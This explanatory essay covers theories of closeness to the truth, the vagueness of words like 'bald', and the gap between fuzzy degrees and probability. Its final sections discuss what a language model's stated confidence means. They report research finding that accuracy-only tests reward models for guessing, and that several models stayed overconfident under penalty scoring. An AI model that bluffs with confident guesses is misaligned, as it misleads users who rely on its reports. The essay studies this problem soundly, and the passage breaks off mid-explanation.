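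In 1963 Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth that uses only logic and the concept of truth. He divided everything that follows from a theory into true and false consequences. Theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if *A* has all of *B*'s true consequences, *A* has no false consequences that *B* lacks, and the two theories don't have exactly the same consequences.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the general proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, and a weather example can illustrate it. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast *A* is "cold, rainy and windy", and forecast *B* is "cold, dry and still". *A* has one mistake and *B* has three, so *A* ought to be closer to the truth.

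*A* does have a true consequence that *B* lacks, "it is rainy". But the extra truth brings an extra falsehood with it:

1. Since *A* is false, it has at least one false consequence, for example "it is cold".
2. "It is cold and rainy" therefore also follows from *A*, and it is false.
3. It doesn't follow from *B*, because then "it is rainy" would follow from *B* as well.
4. So *A* has a false consequence that *B* lacks.

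Nor can *A* win by having fewer falsehoods:

1. "It is dry" is a false consequence of *B* that *A* lacks.
2. "If it is cold, it is dry" also follows from *B*. Logicians count an "if" sentence as false only when its first part is true and its second part false. It isn't cold, so they count this one as true.
3. It doesn't follow from *A*, because together with "it is cold" it would give "it is dry".
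4. So *B* has a true consequence that *A* lacks.

The same steps work for any two false theories. In this small example, each complete forecast has 128 logically distinct consequences. If the forecast is false, 64 are true and 64 are false, whether it contains one mistake or three.

The definition has another unwelcome result. A tautology, such as "it is raining or it isn't", has no false consequences, so under this definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than a tautology. That includes Newton's theory of gravity, even though a tautology contains no information.

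Popper was tempted to count only true consequences, but this would make "there are nine planets and they are all made of green cheese" closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because it implies everything the shorter claim implies and more. Critics call this the child's play objection, because anyone could improve a false theory by adding any claim to it. Other philosophers counted both true and false consequences but left some out of the comparison. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) mentions proposals that compare only the axioms of each theory, only its simpler consequences, or only those that follow by certain kinds of inference. That is a reasonable response, since the proof depends on contrived sentences such as "if it is cold, it is dry". But it requires a way to tell contrived sentences from basic ones, and Miller later attacked that distinction.

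### Counting mistakes

Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, working separately, started instead from how similar one possible state of the world is to another. With three conditions there are eight possible kinds of weather, and Tichý measured how far each is from the actual weather by counting the conditions on which they differ. A claim such as "it is hot" leaves four kinds of weather open. One proposal is to take the average of their distances:

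| Claim | Truth value | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0.5 |
| Hot | True | 1 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 1 |
| Hot or not hot | True | 1.5 |
| Cold | False | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 |

(The encyclopedia's table gives 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the distances average 1 and 2.) The forecast with one mistake now ranks above both the forecast with three and the tautology.

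Averaging can also place a more informative truth further from the whole truth. "It is hot or dry" and "it is hot, dry or windy" are both true, and the first contains more information, yet it averages 1.5 mistakes and the second only about 1.43. Niiniluoto rejects Graham Oddie's definition for failures of this kind, because he holds that replacing a truth with a stronger truth is always progress. His own measure is the average of the smallest distance among the possibilities left open and the sum of all their distances. This ranks the two truths as he wants, with 4.5 for the stronger and 5 for the weaker. But it also gives "cold and dry" 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" 3, so on this measure, adding a third mistake to a forecast that already has two can bring it closer to the truth. Nobody has found a set of convincing principles that only one measure satisfies.

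Miller had a deeper objection. He introduced two new words for the weather. It is *minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. People who know whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so they can describe every kind of weather with the new words. The actual weather is hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and the forecasts translate as follows:

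| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The new words reverse the ranking, although all three forecasts are false in either language. Calling "minnesotan" an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy" doesn't help, because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and minnesotan, or neither" and call that artificial.

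Some philosophers reply that only some words pick out real properties, and that only those properties count. A critic may object that we would then need to know which properties are real before we could estimate how close a theory is to the truth. But evidence can also help us work out which properties are real. For example, rain wets the streets on both hot and cold days, whereas a hot wet day and a cold dry day share few effects that would justify using one word for both.

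Tichý and Oddie deny that the translations are correct. In the first language, "cold, rainy and windy" is one change away from the actual weather, but its supposed translation is three changes away in the second. If distance is part of a possibility's identity, these must be different possibilities, so the two sentences mean different things. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two teams of forecasters could look at the same sky and make predictions that come true in exactly the same weather, yet one team would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

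Niiniluoto accepts that closeness to the truth is relative to a conceptual framework, a set of terms for describing the world. People choose the framework, but which of its sentences are true depends on the world. He proposes comparing rival theories within a framework that includes the terms of both. That alone doesn't settle Miller's example, because each of the three forecasts contains three mistakes when all five weather words are counted. Someone, such as a farmer who wants to know about rain, still has to decide which words matter for the question. Once they have, there is a right answer about which forecast is closer to the truth.

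### Reversing numerical predictions

In 1975 Miller extended his objection to numerical predictions. Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees in each of two towns. Theory *A* predicts 21 and 19, and theory *B* predicts 22 in both, so *A* is closer in each town. But one could report the same facts using two different quantities: the first temperature minus the second, and twice the first minus the second. Their true values are 0 and 20. *A* is wrong by 2 and 3, and *B* by 0 and 2, so *B* is closer on both.

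Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, answers that real measurements and predictions always have some uncertainty, and that the change of numbers then doesn't alter the ranking, at least in some important cases. He thinks Miller's result applies only when there is no uncertainty. In the example of the two towns, if each thermometer is typically wrong by about 1 degree, independently of the other, a statistician can add the squares of the two errors and get 2 for *A* and 8 for *B*. With the other two numbers, the thermometers' mistakes are larger and tend to go together, and allowing for this gives 2 and 8 again.

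This solution depends on the instruments. If people had devices that measured the other two numbers directly, each with an independent error of about 1 degree, the totals would be 13 for *A* and 4 for *B*. So Eyre has a good reason to prefer one ranking in a given scientific situation, but it depends on how people measure, not just on the two theories.

Romero (2026) acknowledges such choices in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, which proposes a way to score scientific claims. He divides the difference between the claimed and measured values by a scale suited to the problem, then subtracts the result from 1. Any claim that is wrong by more than the scale gets 0. If John's measured height is 180 cm and someone claims he is 178 cm tall, the score is about 0.99 on a scale of 180 cm and 0.5 on a scale of 4 cm, which a tailor might prefer.

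For a description with several parts, Romero averages the scores. Suppose one description is exactly right about one quantity but scores 0 on another, while a second description is off by 0.6 of the scale on both. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.4. Squaring the errors before subtracting them from 1 leaves the first average at 0.5 but raises the second to 0.64, so the second description now scores higher. Romero therefore recommends checking whether a comparison depends on the scale or the formula.

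His scores are also estimates, because he compares claims with measurements. If a property's real value is 100 but a faulty instrument gives 110, the claim "110" scores 1 and the correct claim, "100", scores 0.9 on a scale of 100. Correcting the instrument reverses the scores, although the facts have not changed.

### Close to the truth and certainly false

A score of 0.99 for "John is 178 cm tall" measures how close the claim is to the truth, not how likely it is to be true. If the tape is accurate to a few millimetres, the claim is almost certainly false. A claim can also be certain but far from the whole truth, such as "There are zero or more planets." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* points out that "There are seven planets" is certainly false, even though no other false answer is closer to the truth.

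People rarely know the whole truth, so they can usually only estimate how close a claim comes to it. Niiniluoto does this with probabilities. If the *C*ᵢ are the possible complete truths, *E* is the evidence, and Tr(*H*, *C*ᵢ) is how close claim *H* would be if *C*ᵢ were the complete truth, the estimate is

ver(*H* | *E*) = ∑ P(*C*ᵢ | *E*) × Tr(*H*, *C*ᵢ)

Suppose a forecaster thinks that heat, rain and wind each have an independent 90% chance of occurring tomorrow. The claim that all three will occur has a probability of about 73% and an expected 0.3 mistakes. The tautology "it will be hot or it won't" has a probability of 100% but, with the averaging measure, an expected 1.5 mistakes. Even "hot, rainy and still", which is only 8% likely to be true, has fewer expected mistakes, at 1.1. A forecaster who wanted only to avoid falsehood would choose the tautology, but someone packing a suitcase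 would prefer either of the other two claims.

Learning something true can also move a person further from the truth. Someone who believes that there are either seven planets or 100 is wrong, but seven is nearly right. If they then learn that there are more than seven, which is true, they will conclude that there are 100.

The Brier score for credences ignores how close a false answer is to the truth. Someone who is certain that there are nine planets gets the same score as someone who is certain that there are nine billion, since both are certain of a falsehood and give the correct number a credence of 0. James Joyce, whose accuracy argument relies on scores of this kind, defended this. Kepler was wrong about the exact shape of the Earth's orbit, as Copernicus had been, but Joyce thought that Kepler's belief led him to more true beliefs about other things, such as how the Earth's distance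 from the Sun varies with the seasons, so his total score would be better. The encyclopedia replies that this doesn't work in general, for the same reason that Popper's account failed. Two complete false answers to a question have equally many true consequences, so if every consequence has the same weight, they get the same total.

### The borderline bald man

Approximate claims are easy to confuse with vague ones. Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is clearly false, though close to the truth, while "Alan is tall" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* says that if vague claims have degrees of truth, "Alan is tall" has a high degree, but that it is less close to the truth than the false claim that he is exactly 178 cm tall.

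A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does. The ancient Greeks knew a puzzle about such words. A man with no hairs on his head is bald. If a man is bald, one more hair will not stop him being bald. If we repeat this step 100,000 times, it follows that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

Philosophers and logicians have offered four main explanations of what goes wrong. The first uses fuzzy logic, which grew out of the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets. A claim can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the degree of "not *p*" is 1 minus the degree of *p*, "*p* and *q*" has the smaller of the two degrees, and "*p* or *q*" has the larger. If Tom is a perfect borderline case, "Tom is bald" has degree 0.5. Each step in the puzzle is then very slightly less than completely true, and over 100,000 steps the losses add up.

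Supervaluationists, following a 1975 paper by Kit Fine, consider all the acceptable ways of making "bald" precise, such as "fewer than 30,000 hairs" or "fewer than 31,000 hairs". A claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Tom is bald" is therefore neither true nor false, but "Tom is bald or not bald" is true, because it holds wherever one draws the line. The puzzle fails because each way of drawing the line makes one of its steps false. The drawback is that "there is a number of hairs at which baldness stops" also comes out true, although it is not true of any particular number that baldness stops there.

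Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that "bald" already has a sharp boundary, a conclusion most people find incredible. On his view, one step in the puzzle is false, and Tom is either bald or not. The boundary depends on how people use the word. If they had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have moved by a few hairs, and nobody would have noticed. A person who guessed the right number would therefore be right only by luck, so nobody can know where the boundary is. Critics ask how people's loose use of a word could select one exact number of hairs. Williamson admits that he cannot explain this in detail, but replies that his view keeps ordinary logic, and that failing to understand how something happens doesn't show that it doesn't happen.

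In *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997), Dorothy Edgington accepted degrees of truth, which she called verities, but argued that they obey the rules of probability. Her solution to the puzzle uses a theorem about probabilities. In a valid argument, the conclusion's probability can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls. If 100,000 premises each have a verity that falls short of 1 by one part in 100,000, the conclusion may have a verity of 0.

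To compare the four accounts, suppose that Sam has slightly more hair than Tom, and that "Sam is bald" has degree 0.4:

| Claim | Fuzzy logic (minimum rule) | Supervaluationism | Williamson | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is bald | 0.5 | Neither true nor false | True or false, but nobody knows which | 0.5 |
| Tom is bald and not bald | 0.5 | False | False | 0 |
| Tom is bald or not bald | 0.5 | True | True | 1 |
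| Sam is bald and Tom is not | 0.4 | False | False | 0 |

The last row is the most damaging for the minimum rule. Sam has more hair than Tom, so nobody could correctly say that Sam is bald and Tom isn't. The rule gives this claim 0.4 because it uses only the two degrees, not how the men compare. Fuzzy logicians have more support on "Tom is bald and not bald", since people do sometimes say that such a man is and isn't bald. When the philosopher David Ripley showed people circles at various distances from a square, many agreed that a circle in the middle of the range both was and wasn't near it. But they may have meant that it was near in one sense and not in another.

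Edgington's rules do better on these examples, but the verities of *p* and *q* alone don't determine the verity of "*p* and *q*". The same was true of Reichenbach's graded truth values and of the probabilities for Ana and Ben in the database. Hosni and Landes (2023) give a short proof in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* that no rule could calculate the probability of "*p* and *q*" from the probabilities of *p* and *q* alone. If *p* has a probability of 0.5, so does "not *p*", and the rule would have to give "*p* and *p*" the same value as "*p* and not *p*". But the first has a probability of 0.5 and the second has a probability of 0.

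The four accounts also differ on step 2 of the argument that began the dispute over the die. Fuzzy logicians, supervaluationists and Edgington all reject that step for borderline cases, because they deny that "Tom is bald" has to be true or false. Williamson accepts it and can treat Tom's baldness like the die under the cup, as a fixed fact that nobody knows. None of the four accounts requires rejecting step 2 for the die, because the die has landed with one face up whichever account of "bald" is right.

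### Two bottles

The engineer James Bezdek published a well-known illustration of the two scales in 1993. A traveller dying of thirst in the desert finds two bottles. The liquid in one belongs to the class of drinkable liquids to degree 0.91, and the liquid in the other has a 0.91 probability of belonging to that class. (*Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells the story with 0.9.) The traveller should choose the first bottle, which might contain slightly muddy water but cannot contain acid, because acid would have a degree of 0 or close to it. The second may well contain good water, but about nine in every hundred such bottles contain something undrinkable, perhaps a poison.

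Bezdek then imagined that someone finds beer in the first bottle and hydrochloric acid in the second. The beer is still drinkable to degree 0.91, but the probability that the acid is drinkable is now 0.

Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, objected that probability can be used in a way much closer to Bezdek's use of fuzzy membership. For example, 0.91 might be the probability that a randomly chosen person would call the liquid drinkable, and that number could stay the same after someone identified the liquid as beer. The objection is fair to the extent that Bezdek compared a degree of truth with only one kind of probability. But the traveller still needs to know whether the 0.91 on a label refers to opinions about a known liquid or to the risk that an unknown liquid is deadly.

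De Finetti had warned against a similar confusion long before. Polish logicians had developed many-valued logics, which have more than two truth values. According to Hosni and Landes, de Finetti regarded these as an alternative to probability, not to ordinary logic. In a 1936 paper, he argued that a person who calls a claim "doubtful" doesn't yet know whether it is true or false, so "doubtful" is not a third truth value.

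The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have repeatedly made the same distinction in artificial intelligence, where programs may have to handle vague and uncertain information together. In their example, which also uses a bottle, "the bottle is full" is half true of a half-full bottle if "full" can be true to a degree. But suppose you know that a bottle is either completely full or completely empty, and think each equally likely. You then give "the bottle is full" a probability of 50%, even though you know the bottle is not half full.

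They also explained what happens when someone applies fuzzy rules to credences. A claim that must be either true or false cannot be true together with its negation, so the credence in "*p* and not *p*" should be 0. By the minimum rule, this credence is the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, where *x* is the credence in *p*. That is 0 only if *x* is 0 or 1. Someone who applied the rule to the die would therefore reach the same conclusion as the player who objected to "83%", but only by using a rule that credences need not obey.

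Edgington holds that credence and verity follow the same rules, so the arithmetic cannot show which of them a number measures, but asking what would change the number can help. If Tom is wearing a hat, and you know that he has either a thick head of hair or none, your credence that he is bald may be 0.5, and it will go to 1 or 0 when he takes the hat off. If the barber has counted every hair and found that Tom is a borderline case, Edgington would say that the verity of "Tom is bald" is 0.5 and that no further counting will change it. Williamson would answer that the barber still doesn't know where baldness ends, and that 0.5 can only be the barber's credence that Tom is on the bald side of that line.

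## One answer from a language model: what a stated confidence means

A percentage next to a chatbot's answer could measure several different things, so it needs the same care as the 0.91 on Bezdek's bottles. In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, Freiberger (2025) asked the chatbot for the capital of Equatorial Guinea and how sure it was. ChatGPT answered Malabo, with 99% confidence. Its explanation for the remaining 1% was that the country was moving its capital to Ciudad de la Paz, on the mainland, and the move might have happened since its information was collected.

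The answer was true in November 2025. On 3 January 2026, a presidential decree made Ciudad de la Paz the capital and gave public institutions a year to move there, according to Daily Tribune's *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026). The Government of Equatorial Guinea's *S.E. Nguema Obiang Mangue supervisa el avance de las obras*, a notice of 23 November 2026, calls the city the new administrative capital and describes construction still under way. The World Bank's country profile, *Equatorial Guinea*, gives both answers. It refers to "the capital, Malabo" in one sentence, and in the next it mentions the decree and adds that ministries still operate from Malabo and Bata.

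Someone who asks today and means the legal capital should therefore get the answer "Ciudad de la Paz". The decree makes that true, much as an entry in the land register makes someone the legal owner of a house. Someone who wants to know where the ministries are should still hear about Malabo and Bata. The decree doesn't make ChatGPT's answer false in retrospect, because "The capital is Malabo" expressed a claim about November 2025 when Freiberger read it, and the same words express a different claim now.

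### The words, the confidence and the repetition

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Apart from whether its answer is true, we can ask how probable its words were, what confidence the answer states, and whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

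Suppose a model replies "Malabo" 70% of the time, "The capital is Malabo" 25% of the time, and names another city 5% of the time. The reply "Malabo" has a probability of 70%, although 95% of replies name Malabo. Neither figure is the probability that Malabo is the capital. For example, if a user asks for the most common wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", a good model will give "Sydney" a probability close to 100%, but that isn't evidence that Sydney is the capital.

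Freiberger first assumed that the 99% came directly from probabilities of this kind. ChatGPT replied that the figure was instead a qualitative estimate based on "reasoning". A chatbot's description of how it works is weak evidence, as her article also suggests. Sinead Williamson of Apple and her colleagues tested whether 20 models could summarise in words the range of answers they would give to a question. The researchers concluded that current models are "incapable of revealing what they are uncertain about".

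There is better evidence that the two numbers differ. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models how likely various claims were and recorded the probabilities of the numbers they might write. In one example, a model had an 80.3% probability of writing "95", a 17.9% probability of writing "90", and small probabilities of writing 98, 85 or 80. A user would therefore have had an 80.3% chance of seeing a stated confidence of 95%.

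Asking again can expose a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A reader who has never heard of Kalai can tell that at least two of these are wrong. (All three are, as his birthday is in the autumn.)

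Agreement between a model's repeated answers is harder to interpret. Suppose a model always gives the right birthday for half the people on a list and picks a date at random for the others. If it gives the same date twice for someone, the probability that the date is right is about 99.7%, because two random dates rarely match. But a model that has learned a popular mistake may answer "Sydney" a hundred times in a row when asked for the capital of Australia.

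### Random programs and fixed facts

People often argue that nobody can rely on language models for facts, because models are probabilistic and facts are not. A University of Maryland blog post, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, claims that models "have zero idea what's true" and know only the probabilities of words. In its main example, ChatGPT named *Snow White* (1937) as the first feature-length animated film, then agreed that *El Apóstol* (1917) was the first when the user mentioned it.

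That chatbot was wrong about the film, but randomness wasn't the reason. A program that prints "Sydney" whenever it's asked for the capital of Australia is deterministic and always wrong. Rabin's primality test chooses numbers at random, and a composite number passes ten rounds of it less than one time in a million.

Users can also remove a language model's randomness by making it always choose the most probable token. Suppose it is asked for the capital of Australia and answers in one word. If "Canberra" has a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 10%, this raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 100%, but if "Canberra" has 40% and "Sydney" 60%, it lowers the share from 40% to zero.

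Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate, meaning produce plausible falsehoods. It has a calculator and a stored list of questions and answers, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Its accuracy depends on that list. An entry giving Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea would have become false on 3 January, although nobody had changed it.

A better argument against relying on models is that in pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to give high probabilities to the texts they have collected, whether those texts are true or false. In 2024, Kalai and Santosh Vempala published a theory that defined facts in a similar way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory has no notion of truth beyond what the source of the documents might contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a mistake on Wikipedia counts as a fact,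 and a truth that Wikipedia omits counts as a hallucination. This is a closed-world assumption, like the one about the airline's timetable.

The argument shows that pretraining doesn't aim at truth, but not that the results are usually false. If most of the texts that mention a fact get it right, a model that imitates them will usually get it right too. Models rarely make mistakes about capitals, because the training texts name those cities often. Equatorial Guinea is now an exception, because most of the texts that name its capital are out of date.

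### Why training produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* classifies every plausible text as either an error, if it contains a falsehood, or valid, if it doesn't. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model, however, gives each text a probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will usually produce some errors even if its training texts contain none.

They imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the training source and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item. If there are *N* possible errors, the language model can take the quiz by labelling a text "valid" when its probability is above 1/*N*. The proof then has three steps:

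1. Suppose the model wrongly labels a tenth of the errors "valid". Each of them has a probability above 1/*N*, so together they have a probability of more than a tenth. The model will produce one of them more than a tenth of the time.
2. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid items. In the training source, texts below the 1/*N* line then have a total probability of a tenth. A model that fits the source well gives them about the same total. If there are far fewer valid texts than errors, nearly all of that tenth must go to errors.
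3. The errors in step 1 are above the line and those in step 2 are below it, so the model produces errors at least about a fifth of the time. Its failure rate on the whole quiz was a tenth.

In general, if *V* is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to texts above the line,

error rate ≥ 2 × (failure rate on the quiz) − *V*/*N* − δ

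The quiz is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to estimate how many birthdays a model will not have learned. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training texts occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

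The proof does not apply to a model that has learned to say "I don't know" often enough, because δ is then large. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, therefore denies that hallucinations are inevitable. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer.

### When a guess pays

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them more helpful and accurate, and then test them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who select models by such scores will select models that guess.

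They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

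| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

(The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

The rule also gives a stated confidence a practical meaning, as de Finetti's ticket prices did for credences. A person who is 99% sure should be willing to answer even if the loss from a mistake is up to 99 times the gain from a correct answer. At 65%, the limit is less than twice the gain. Freiberger writes that if she were a doctor checking a diagnosis, she would be reassured by 99% but would turn to human experts at 65%, which fits the rule if a wrong diagnosis is much worse than a delay.

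Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions and stating the scoring with each one. The models declined more questions when the threshold was higher, but still too few. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have done. With a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

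The same experiment shows how scoring can discourage a useful precaution. The researchers had each model answer twice, compare the two answers, and decline if they disagreed. This reduced mistakes but also lowered the share of questions answered correctly, so an ordinary test would count it as a change for the worse. Under the stated rules, the precaution improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

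### Calibrated but uninformative

Like Knowledge Vault's probabilities, a model's stated confidences are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 756 | 75.6% |

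This model is perfectly calibrated, and so is a second model that gives the same 1,000 answers but states a confidence of 75.6% every time. The second model's confidences don't help a user decide which answers to check. With a threshold of 75%, a user of the first model would keep only the top two rows, with 636 right answers and 64 wrong ones, and score 636 − 3 × 64 = 444 points. A user of the second would keep all 1,000 answers and score 756 − 3 × 244 = 24. The first model also has a better Brier score, about 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the second (lower is better).

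Researchers have reached different conclusions about how well calibrated real models are. In the talk that prompted Freiberger's article, Williamson said that they are generally well calibrated. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reproduces charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after further training. The four models in the 2026 experiment were clearly overconfident. These results are compatible because the GPT-4 charts compare the model's probabilities for the letters A to D with the correct answers, whereas the 2026 experiment tested decisions about whether to answer at all, on questions that models often get wrong. The four models in that experiment came out in 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

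One correct answer about Equatorial Guinea can't show whether ChatGPT's 99% confidence was calibrated. Testing that would take many answers given with 99% confidence, preferably about facts likely to change soon. A model's confidence should also fall as its information gets older. A program that has no information after 2025 and still answers "Malabo, 99%" in December 2026 has not allowed for a move of the capital that was in its records.

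### Confidences that contradict each other

Even someone who doesn't know the answers can check whether a model's confidences are coherent. The claim that Ana was born in Lisbon in 1984 is narrower than the claim that she was born in Lisbon, so it cannot be more probable. If a model gives the narrower claim 70% and the broader one 60%, a bookmaker can guarantee that anyone who trades tickets at those prices loses money, like the player who paid £1.10 for two tickets on the die.

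Freedman and Toni ran this check on seven models released in 2024 or earlier, using 400 claims that people could reasonably be unsure about. Each claim had a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. GPT-4o, which they tested on 100 of the claims, gave the narrower version a lower confidence than the original in 66% of pairs and the broader version a higher one in 74%. Its confidence in a claim and its confidence in the negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 5 points in 82% of pairs and by more than 15 points in 46%.

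The figures for narrower and broader claims overstate the incoherence somewhat, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. The axioms allow a narrower claim to be exactly as probable as a broader one, and a model that answers in round numbers will sometimes give both the same figure. When they calculated the confidence from the probabilities of the numbers GPT-4o might write, which makes ties rare, the share of correct results rose to 76% for narrower claims and 83% for broader ones. About one pair in five was still in the wrong order. The totals for a claim and its negation hardly improved, so ties cannot explain those failures.

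*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, by Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), describes a way to make use of such contradictions. They ask a model to verify a claim, and separately to refute it. There are four main outcomes:

| | Cannot refute it | Refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies it | Treat as true | Contradiction |
| Cannot verify it | Undecided | Treat as false |

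Accepting only the two clear outcomes raised a combined measure of accuracy on true and false claims by about 6 percentage points on two sets of questions, but the system left more claims undecided. Allen and colleagues also applied the method to 940 statements about the safety of medicines, most of which a program had inferred from the rest. The method found 92 contradictions, including one involving an inference that opioids are not addictive. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every claim. They used a logic in which it doesn't, so the program could keep reasoning about the other medicines.

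Allen and colleagues' example of an undecided claim is that America was discovered in 1492. The model could neither verify nor refute it, which they attribute to incomplete knowledge. But the model's replies mention both the indigenous peoples and the Norse explorers who arrived earlier. The difficulty is that "discovered" may or may not mean "discovered by Europeans after the Norse", and learning more about the past would not resolve this.

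### Do models have credences?

If a model contradicts itself this often, perhaps it has no credences to report. In another example, from the University of Maryland post, Bard named a 1908 film as the first animated short, then agreed with the user that a 1906 film was the first. Someone who gave way so easily would seem to have no opinion. But when the user mentioned a film from 1900, Bard replied that it didn't count as the first because it wasn't traditional hand-drawn animation. Freedman and Toni's standard is higher. They hold that any agent that breaks the axioms of probability lacks the capacity for robust probabilistic reasoning. Most people would fail that test too, but philosophers still say that people have credences, though incoherent ones.

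Ramsey and de Finetti measured credences by how people act when something is at stake. By that standard, the four models in the 2026 experiment had something like credences, because they answered fewer questions when mistakes carried a larger penalty.

To find out what a model treats as true, other researchers train a second program, called a probe, to predict whether a sentence is true from the numbers the model calculates while processing it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested such methods on 16 models and found that common methods sometimes do worse than asking the model. Their own probe classifies statements as true, false or neither. They report that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third signal that differs from both.

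The probe finds information about truth that is not just the probability of the next token, which is some evidence against the claim that models have only word probabilities. It also suggests that one number between 0 and 1 may leave something out, because a statement can score low for "true" without scoring high for "false". But "neither" is a fact about the model, not a third truth value for the statement, as de Finetti said of "doubtful".

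The most serious difficulty with attributing credences to models is that different ways of measuring them can give different results. A model may write "99%", name Malabo in 95% of its replies, and have internal states that a probe scores at 80%. There is no agreed reason to call one of these figures, rather than another, its credence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid the word "know" and write of "internal probabilistic knowledge", while Williamson's group uses what a model "actually believes in" to mean the answers it is likely to give.

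Users don't need to answer this question to make use of a model's stated confidence. Somebody who has compared a barometer's readings with the rain can use it to decide whether to take an umbrella, even though the barometer has no opinion about the weather. If the answers a model gave with 99% confidence on similar questions were right 99% of the time, a user has good reason to be about 99% sure of a new answer given with the same confidence. But a user who has read about the January decree has better reason to believe a different answer.

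### Saying less

A model that is unsure can also give a less specific answer. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the model's best guess is 1893. With invented probabilities and a penalty of 3 for mistakes, the expected scores are:

| Answer | Probability of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 40% | −1.40 |
| Between 1892 and 1894 | 70% | −0.20 |
| The 1890s | 90% | 0.60 |
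| The nineteenth century | 99% | 0.96 |

"The 1890s" is worth saying where "1893" isn't, and most users would find it more helpful than "I don't know". But this scoring gives every true answer 1 point, so it favours the vaguest one. Somebody has to decide how much precision is worth, which depends on whether the reader is dating a photograph or checking the date on a plaque.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that does this automatically. In their example, a model answers "Los Angeles" when someone asks for the largest city in the United States. The system works as follows:

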